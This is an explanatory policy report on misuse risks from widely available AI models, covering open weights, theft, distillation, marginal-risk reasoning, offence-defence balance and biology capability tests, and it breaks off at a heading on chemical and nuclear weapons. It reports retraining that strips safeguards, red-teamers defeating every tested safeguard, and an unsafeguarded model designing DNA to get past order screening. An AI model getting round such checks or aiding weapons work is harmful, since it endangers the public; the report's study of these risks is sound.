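# Risks from widely available AI models: weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and political persuasion at scale

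## What it means for capable AI to be widely available

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The general-purpose ones, most of them large language models trained on vast amounts of text, can answer questions, translate, write software and work through long tasks. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Most of that use is harmless or helpful, but some of the same abilities could also help a state, an armed group or a single person hurt others. Three dangers stand out for international security: help with weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and political persuasion at scale.

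Governments have long limited dangerous technologies by controlling scarce things such as enriched uranium, missile parts and certain chemicals. An AI model is harder to control because it is stored as a file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Finding good values for these numbers is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But once the weights exist, anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

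### How capability reaches new users

There are four main routes, and they differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Route | What the developer can see | Can it withdraw the model? | Can it repair faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, paid or free | Requests and answers | Yes, for one user or for all | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Published weights | Download counts, at most | No | Only for users who choose to install a new version |
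| Theft of weights | Perhaps the break-in, and nothing after it | No | No |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | The questions, while the copying goes on | It can close the account, but the finished copy stays | Not in the copy |

Most people know AI models as hosted services, which run on machines controlled by the developer or a partner company and show the user only the answers. A model available only this way is a closed model. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer of a closed model can update filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the system down. These measures, along with training the model to refuse certain requests, are its safeguards. They don't always work, partly because a free account may need little more than an email address, so a banned user can come back under another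 name. A developer can also keep a model from the general public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Another is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month from a single hosting site, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). People often call these models "open source", which usually claims too much, since most developers keep back the training data and code and some attach licence conditions. (A licence is not much of an obstacle to someone planning an attack.)

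There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patient data on site. Researchers can study how the model works internally. Developers in poorer countries, who could not afford to train such models themselves, have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and read medical images.

Publishing a model also can't be undone. Hosting sites can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders many casual misusers, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere or will have kept one. Users who run the model on their own computer can leave out any filter that sits outside it, and can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. Thousands of altered versions without safeguards are already in circulation. Precautions a developer takes before release last somewhat better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global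 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring that knowledge through later retraining as models with protections added after training. Enough retraining can still undo this protection.

Retraining can weaken the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. Many companies let paying customers retrain a closed model for their own purposes, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who weakened safeguards by retraining both an open-weight model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Restricting the distribution of weights doesn't remove this weakness, so one objection is that this section distinguishes too sharply between open and closed models. However, customers retrain a closed model on the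 developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the data, test the result and cancel the account, which it can't do for a copy on a private computer.

A thief could steal the most capable model of all, and the developer might never find out. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of model theft. Bengio and colleagues say that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, in practice the intelligence services of a few states.

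The last route is distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. Someone asks a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model usually gains some but not all of the first one's skill, at a fraction of what it would cost to develop that skill from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The security problem is that whoever trains the copy decides which safeguards it has and whether to publish its weights.

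The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so even if a closed model never leaks, its developer has only a temporary lead.

### What it takes to use a model fully

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may still lack the hardware to use them. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about a day. To run the model at a useful speed, the user has to fit the whole file into fast memory. That takes at least thirteen data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more likely sixteen. At $3 an hour each, sixteen cost about $35,000 a month to rent, though prices vary a good deal. Smaller models run on a single processor or even a good laptop, but they are less capable.

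One such installation can answer many people at once, so an occasional question costs almost nothing. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, cost more to run. An agent looking for a way into a company's network may try and fail repeatedly for days, and its operator may want to run a hundred copies against a hundred companies. An actor is resource-rich if it has the computing power, tools, money, data or accounts to keep many copies running for a long time. Few actors are resource-rich. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

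*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the general point that the importance of computing power, data, talent and cost varies by application. Hacking many targets at once takes a lot of computing power. Writing political messages takes little, but the operator is limited by the supply of convincing accounts and of people who pay attention. Advice on a biological weapon would take even less, but the recipient would still need a laboratory and hands-on experience.

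An individual, a criminal group and a state could all download the same weights. Zhang compares possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

An individual can run a small model at home or rent a large one for a few evenings. They use it mainly as a tutor and assistant, and can ask it as many questions as they like. It can fill gaps in their knowledge and write code, but it cannot supply colleagues, premises or equipment.

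A criminal group starts with more resources. It may have income from earlier crimes, servers, stolen passwords and people who know how to move money, and it can afford to leave agents running for weeks. Because it wants to make money, it is more likely to choose computer attacks than weapons that kill indiscriminately and provoke the strongest response a state can make. Terrorist and armed groups may have similar resources without that restraint, and they range from a handful of friends to organisations that hold territory.

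A state can retrain the model on secret data, run it in its own data centres, apply the model's advice in its own laboratories and wait years for a result. Its experts may already know most of what the model could tell them, so it mainly gains labour and speed. States with moderate resources, which have money and facilities but too few specialists, could gain the most. According to Zhang, Anthropic raised this case in February 2026, when it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

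### The three dangers and their limits

Weapons of mass destruction are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and would probably cause more contamination and fear than deaths. Drones and guns are not included, however many people they kill. AI helps with a weapon of mass destruction when it brings a person or programme closer to a working one by explaining, planning or working out why an attempt failed. Bajema and Zarka (2026) note in *Revolution or Evolution?* how heavily these weapons have relied on human expertise. A model might supply that expertise. The treaties against these weapons bind governments, and since 2004 Security Council Resolution 1540 has also obliged every state to keep them from non-state groups. That duty becomes harder to meet if part of the expertise can be downloaded,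 and a contagious disease can spread across borders no matter who released it.

A cyberattack breaks into a computer system, spies on it, alters it or disables it. Ordinary fraud, such as using a chatbot to write a touching plea for money, deceives a person without attacking a system. But break-ins often start with a deceptive email that gets an employee to give up a password, and such an email counts as part of the attack. States use cyberattacks to spy on each other and can use them to damage each other's power grids or hospitals. The victim often cannot tell quickly who did it. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, imagine an incident large enough to paralyse much of a society. They argue that if the public no longer trusts what its government tells it, the government may struggle to contain demands to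 blame another state and strike back.

Political persuasion should be measured by how much it changes what people believe about public affairs, whether they vote and whom they support. The amount of false material in circulation is a poor measure, because invented articles persuade nobody if they go unread, and a chatbot can win voters over with accurate facts. Persuasion becomes a matter between states when one government tries to sway another country's election or weaken its public's support for an ally or a war. Governments usually do this through an influence operation, an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour in which the sponsor hides or misrepresents itself.

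### From the 2018 report to the United Nations

This report's grouping of risks draws heavily on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which sorted deliberate misuse into digital, physical and political security. The 26-author paper built on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. It predicted that AI would lower the cost of attacks that had needed human labour and expertise, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against a wider range of targets. Its physical threats were mostly drones and other machines, and its political threats included surveillance by authoritarian states as well as propaganda.

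Language models changed the examples given for physical misuse. Puscas (2024), in *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer for UNIDIR, gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of how malicious actors might misuse them, which is close to the three risks in this report. Boulanin and colleagues still use drones as their example of physical misuse, since forces in Ukraine and elsewhere fly huge numbers of commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI against the company's declared wishes. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models names four risks to assess by default, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Three match the risks in this report: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capability, and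 harmful manipulation. The fourth, loss of human control over a model, differs because it needs no malicious user.

At the United Nations, diplomats have begun to speak of AI "proliferation", a word they know from nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) observes that until recently they mostly meant armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. The institute's current project includes a case study on language models. The project first examines how malicious actors could obtain AI capabilities, and then whether existing arms control and export rules could be adapted to address this. Responsibility is divided, however. The General Assembly confined its scientific panel to non-military matters, so the panel does not cover military uses of AI, including military misuse of chemical and biological technologies. The United States has rejected the Global Dialogue on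 AI Governance, the forum that received the panel's findings in July 2026, arguing that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The United Nations panel lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. No single kind of study could settle how much wider access to AI adds to this danger, or to those of automated cyberattacks and political persuasion. Researchers can use theory to work out under what conditions wider access would lead to more harm, and how much of that harm a new release would add to what existing tools already allow. Tests of a model on its own measure its knowledge and abilities, but not how well a person can act on its answers. Trials with people test this by measuring uplift, which is how much more likely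 a person is to complete a task with AI than with other available means.

Reports of real attacks and influence campaigns show what people have done with AI. These reports are biased towards hosted services, because many come from companies monitoring their own services, and nobody monitors models on private computers in the same way. Records of past weapons programmes and terrorist plots can show what held earlier groups back, and so whether better information would have helped them. For attacks that have never happened, there are only expert forecasts, which have to draw on all of the evidence above.

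## The theory: how wider access could produce more harm

The argument that wider access to AI will lead to more harm depends on five premises: capability gets cheaper, more actors obtain it, some of them intend harm, AI removes what was stopping them, and defences do not keep pace. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the premises are more plausible for cyberattacks than for weapons of mass destruction or propaganda.

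### Capability gets cheaper

Training a program to recognise the photographs in a standard test collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls in cost to two kinds of progress: a dollar buys more computing, about twice as much every two years in the period it covers, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. A model's performance is p = g(f(i)), where f(i) is the amount of computing that i dollars buys and g turns computing into performance. Both functions improve over time.

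A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. They illustrate both effects with a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and an ability that appears once a model is good enough. The company gets the ability first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the company has a much better model.

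The objection to the first premise is that even as AI gets cheaper, the richest developers should usually reach a dangerous ability before anyone else. They could then use their better models to protect people against the weaker ones. How much this helps depends on how far a better model still outperforms a weaker one at the task in question. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer who spends ten times as much on that task gains almost nothing, and latecomers catch up. Some kinds of misuse may have a similar ceiling. Once a model writes a deceptive email that most employees believe, a richer developer's model can't write one that is much more believable.

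Developers with less money may be the first to build AI with some dangerous abilities. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological tools like it could matter for weapons.

### More actors obtain it

Pilz and colleagues first assume that people only use models they trained themselves, then drop the assumption. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, the cost of training no longer stops people from using the model.

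Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks it gets harder every year to stop people from obtaining AI with some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The best models keep improving, while that fixed level gets cheaper to reach. She distinguishes this aim from limiting who can build the best model of the day, which takes an enormous computing cluster that is hard to hide. Governments have kept nuclear weapons to nine states, so one might think they could restrict AI too, but Toner compares restricting a fixed level of ability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors there would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

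Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions can delay wider access by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones. A longer delay, they argue, would require governments to control which models and research anyone may publish.

I find no good answer to this for a single copy of a model.

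Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model is easier to stop, because running that many still takes computing power that few actors own and that cloud companies can refuse to rent out.

### Some of them intend harm

If one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction given the chance, then 800 people in a world of eight billion would. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) applies similar reasoning to an imagined history in which physicists in the 1930s discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and eventually hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

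Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, there is no dependable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

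The more one weapon can destroy, the harder it can be to make and still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If they make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they make a disease that kills billions after a single release, only one team has to succeed to cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving in this direction. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. Most of the 800 people would also never start, would lack the patience to finish, or would choose a simpler weapon,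 as terrorists usually have. The assumption that people would try is much safer for cyberattacks and political persuasion, since plenty of people want to steal money through computers or sway an election.

### AI removes what was stopping them

A model may give accurate instructions for something harmful and still add no risk, if the same instructions are a web search away or if instructions were never the obstacle. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the harm its release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Their framework has six steps:

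1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open-weight models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm despite those protections.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

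Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open-weight models increase the danger. In their own assessment, the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images faked from photographs of real people, because the models made them much easier to produce and the available defences were poor. They judged the marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They made that second judgement in February 2024, on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. It needs redoing now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are much better at finding flaws.

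The framework covers only known dangers, and it doesn't weigh the harm from publishing a model against the benefits. It is also hard to apply in practice because developers choose different comparisons. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. Each increase looks small next to the previous model, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the problem is worse for open-weight models, because developers who find that the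 total risk has grown too large cannot withdraw their earlier releases.

Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before capable language models existed, avoids the problem. But as of November 2026, most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### A worked example with five stages

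Suppose a harmful undertaking has five stages that a person must complete, each with an independent 0.5 chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If three of the stages depend on knowledge, and AI raises the chance of success at each of those three to 0.9, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18.2%.

If one of the other two stages is instead a difficult physical task with a 0.02 chance of success, which AI does nothing to improve, the chance of finishing rises from 0.125% to 0.73%. AI still multiplies the chance by 5.8, because that ratio depends only on the three knowledge stages, but the increase is 0.6 percentage points instead of 15. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why the absolute increase matters by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so the same percentage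 rise in both would mean many more extra deaths from heart attacks.

A small chance of success can still matter if enough people try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If ten people separately attempt the undertaking with the difficult physical stage, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1.2% without AI to 7.1% with it. If a hundred people try, it rises from 12% to 52%. AI may also lead people to try who otherwise would not have. If it triples the number of attempts from ten to thirty, as well as making each more likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success rises from 1.2% to 20%.

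Repetition has a similar effect within a single attempt. Someone who can make a hundred independent tries at the stage with a 0.02 chance of success has an 87% chance of getting through it. An agent attacking a computer network may be able to make that many tries overnight, but a person can't keep trying if a failed try uses up their materials or attracts the police.

All of this assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at another. That is rarely true, because someone who is good at one part of a difficult project is often good at the rest. The last two rows of the table drop this assumption. In both, the average chance of success at each stage is 0.5 before AI, as in the first row, and AI again raises the chance at the three knowledge stages to 0.9 for everyone.

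| Who attempts it | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 0.5 chance at each stage | 3.1% | 18.2% | 5.8 |
| The same, but one physical stage is at 0.02 | 0.125% | 0.73% | 5.8 |
| Half have a 0.9 chance at every stage, half have 0.1 | 29.5% | 29.9% | 1.01 |
| Half have 0.9 at knowledge stages and 0.1 at the others, half the reverse | 0.4% | 29.9% | 74 |

AI adds almost nothing when the same people are good at everything, because those who needed the knowledge still fail at the other stages. But if knowledge and practical ability belong to different people, AI gives the practical half the knowledge they lacked, and the chance of success rises 74-fold. A state programme with laboratories and money but too few specialists resembles the practical half, while a lone novice with neither knowledge nor facilities resembles the weaker half in the third row. Even an accurate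 measurement of the average improvement in knowledge doesn't show which case applies.

One way to deal with this is to ask experts for the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the previous one, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does for computer attacks. In the third row, someone who has passed the first stage has an 82% chance of passing the second, because they are probably one of the able ones. Stages can also depend on each other more directly. If advice from a model helps someone see why a physical task failed, and so raises the 0.02 to 0.04, the overall chance doubles again. How much advice can help in this way is disputed, since much practical skill is hard to put into words.

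### Defence does not keep pace

The arguments so far assume that defenders do not respond. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a system has N of them. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws left. With ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5, so better tools for both sides have helped the attacker. But if each finds nine, the number falls to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. They call this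 pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and also found it in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps along a border that large ones can fill.

This is a good reason to doubt that more capable AI must favour attackers in the long run. The result depends on some convenient assumptions, however. Nobody adds new flaws while the search goes on, and the two sides search equally hard. A hospital that finds one flaw in ten while its attacker finds nine leaves the attacker with 8.1, and better AI makes this worse if only the attacker uses it. (If both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.)

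Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example of a widely available tool helping defenders. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard tool of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such changes have been rough, that teenagers could once bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

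Experiments with AI on both sides are still artificial. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers set AI agents against each other in contests where each had to break into the other's machine while protecting its own. When they counted a defence as successful only if the machine also stayed in service, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This does not show that the two are equal. The agents could also change their machines without the weeks of testing that a hospital may need before it changes anything.

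### Why the balance differs by danger

Defenders' great advantage is that they can repair software. A supplier can write one correction and send it to millions of machines, and each machine that installs it is safe from that flaw for good. But an attacker can start using a flaw within hours, while an old factory machine may go years without the correction or never get it. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of the race between attackers and defenders, adds that defenders with a fixed budget have to divide it well between tasks, or the number of successful attacks can grow without limit.

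Defenders can't protect people from a new disease by sending out an update, as they can with software. They have to identify the disease, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug, and persuade people to take it, and AI speeds up only some of these steps. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse pathogens, and it is doubtful that the pattern they describe applies to them, since a defender would have to prepare for nearly all possible diseases before an attack.

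Defenders against biological attacks do better by acting earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order, and governments can track dangerous materials. In the five-stage example, halving the chance of passing the physical stage halves the danger, with or without AI. To cancel out AI's help, defenders would have to reduce that chance from 0.02 to about 0.0034. This is demanding, but it doesn't require knowing which model an attacker uses or controlling that model.

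Persuasion is different again because messages compete for people's limited attention. If every political campaign can suddenly write a hundred times as much, most of the extra text will go unread. Pilz and colleagues observe that in contests over a fixed prize, such as an audience's attention, a small advantage over rivals can bring a large reward. Wide access might therefore do less to change opinion than exclusive access, since rivals' efforts partly cancel out. But a foreign government with better models and thousands of convincing accounts may still drown out a local campaign, and people who see fakes everywhere may stop believing accurate reports as well. Manipulation also has no obvious equivalent of a software fix, and Pilz and colleagues note that protecting individuals from it might require monitoring their private messages.

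### How much time there is to prepare

Toner accepts most of the argument for worrying about misuse but rejects the common conclusion that the only answer is to keep capable models away from most people indefinitely. She proposes making better use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when it becomes clear what the best models can do, or will soon be able to do, and when that ability is widely available. During the buffer, society knows roughly what is coming and can prepare for it.

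Developers can lengthen a buffer by holding back a new model's weights for a while, which delays the buffer's end. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that it starts earlier. Many of the preparations made during a buffer have little to do with AI. For cyberattacks, Toner's examples include training the operators of power and water systems and planning how an economy would recover. For disease, they include stocking protective equipment and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.

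Whether a buffer is long enough depends on what defenders have to do in that time. Six months may be plenty to repair a widely used program but far too short to replace the computers in a country's hospitals or build a vaccine factory. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so the slower preparations have to begin before anyone can be sure that a dangerous ability is coming. In early 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

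She acknowledges that the plan may fail. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan see that kind of surprise as a reason to invest in defences instead of relying on restrictions, because one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a policy that depends on keeping models scarce. Defences already in place would still work, whichever model an attacker used.

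## Tests of models on their own: weapons knowledge and hacking

Preparing for a dangerous ability depends on noticing it early, and the earliest evidence usually comes from tests without a human user. A tester gives the model a set of questions, a design problem or access to a computer network, then grades the result against a known answer, a marking scheme or a simple goal such as reading a protected file. Human experts attempt some of the same tasks so that testers can compare their scores with the model's.

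### How testers find out what a model can do

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, distinguishes several kinds of test. Question sets measure knowledge. Long-form tasks require substantial work, such as a written plan for an experiment. In agent tasks, the model works on its own in a simulated environment with software tools. The institute also employs specialists who try to get past each model's safeguards, and they have succeeded with every system they have tested.

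Safeguards make ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. SecureBio, an organisation that writes biology tests and runs them on new models, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets. On the questions they answered, both did better than the unreleased model SecureBio was examining. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, though even these versions sometimes refuse. Scores also depend on the tools and computing power the tester allows.

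Someone with better tools or more patience than the testers may get better results from a model, so a low score is weak evidence that it is harmless. A high score is good evidence that the model can do the tested task, but not that an attacker needs that task done.

### Biology question sets

The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Each question describes a practical problem from a virus laboratory, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* explains that the questions were designed so that nobody could answer them by searching the internet, and that many call for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally gain through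 laboratory work.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on their own sets of questions.

The experts' score of 22% is low, but such tests have a harsh format, and guessing would score far lower. The related Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 200 questions on which more than one option can be right. If a question has five options and any combination could be the answer, a person who guesses will be right about once in 32 tries. Even so, specialists disagreed with the answer key on nearly four in five questions within their own field, so competent people might dispute some of the answers.

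| Question set | Subject | Human experts | A 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems in virus experiments, often with images | 22% (average) | Claude Mythos 5.1: 58% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Problems in general molecular biology | 33% (median) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60% |
| World-Class Bio | Niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold | All below the model | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% |

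The Mythos score comes from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and safety. The 33% comes from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which describes a Meta model that did about as well as the experts. The other model scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests it took.

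SecureBio has since written a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A score of 31% beats the median expert, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam scored highest, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

When the leading models' scores are so close, a test is little help in judging which model is more dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this problem with item response theory, a method from school exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a is ability and b is difficulty. If a equals b, the chance is 50%, and raising ability by one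 unit lifts it to 73%. If ability is already three units above difficulty, the same improvement lifts the chance only from 95% to 98%, which is easy to miss. They found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. The average score can therefore stay flat even as models improve on those tasks.

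Small differences can also come from how a test is run. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider such gaps meaningful. The gap between the models and the experts is far too large to be explained this way.

### From written answers to laboratory work

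Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. The AI Security Institute has partly tested this by asking models to write complete laboratory protocols. In late 2024, its graders judged some of these protocols accurate for the first time, and those protocols later proved feasible in a real laboratory. The institute also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to correct laboratory work. These results weaken the objection that models only produce plausible text. But a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works for a trained scientist.

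Agent tests resemble a real project more than single questions do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends choosing tasks that match the steps on a path to harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model would complete the whole path. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models beat experts on well-documented tasks that mostly involve writing code, and performed closer to the experts' level on tasks that called for biological creativity. GPT-5.6 Sol could rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions reached 82% of the published performance on average.

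A model's weakness in one part of a project can still make the whole project fail. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models could search databases for the pieces of a DNA design but often failed to put them together in the right order. Anthropic now gives models two long virology tasks and considers a score above 0.80 on them notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

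In another test, models try to design DNA that would get past the software suppliers use to check customers' orders. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually succeeded against one commercial program, using an already known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. The ordinary version refused. Anthropic plans to stop using this test because its automatic grading can accept a design that would fail in a laboratory. The grading can also reject a design that would work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten, but this result is hard to interpret.

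### Specialised biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences. They predict what a sequence will do or propose new sequences, and medical researchers use them to look for drugs. In one demonstration, researchers used such models to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) cites figures from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* showing that only 3% of 375 of these tools surveyed had any safeguards against misuse. The surveyors judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. This means about one in seven of the highest-performing tools is both fully open source and at high risk of misuse. Developers can't withdraw these tools, just as they can't withdraw open-weight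 language models.

Such tools once took specialist training to use well, but language models can now operate them for a user who describes the goal in ordinary words. The models are also becoming good at design themselves. Since 2018, the company Dyno Therapeutics has given a design exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Candidates receive a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, but are not told what the scores measure. They must predict the scores of other sequences and invent new ones that would score highly. Anthropic gave Claude models two hours for the exercise and concluded that one of them, Mythos 5.1, matched the best human candidates.

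The sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic describes success as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model could design new biological sequences. Other tests of this kind may overstate models' abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a program can pass some of them by using simple features such as a sequence's length, without having learned any meaningful biology. A design that scores well on a computer also still has to be made and tested.

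### Chemical and nuclear weapons

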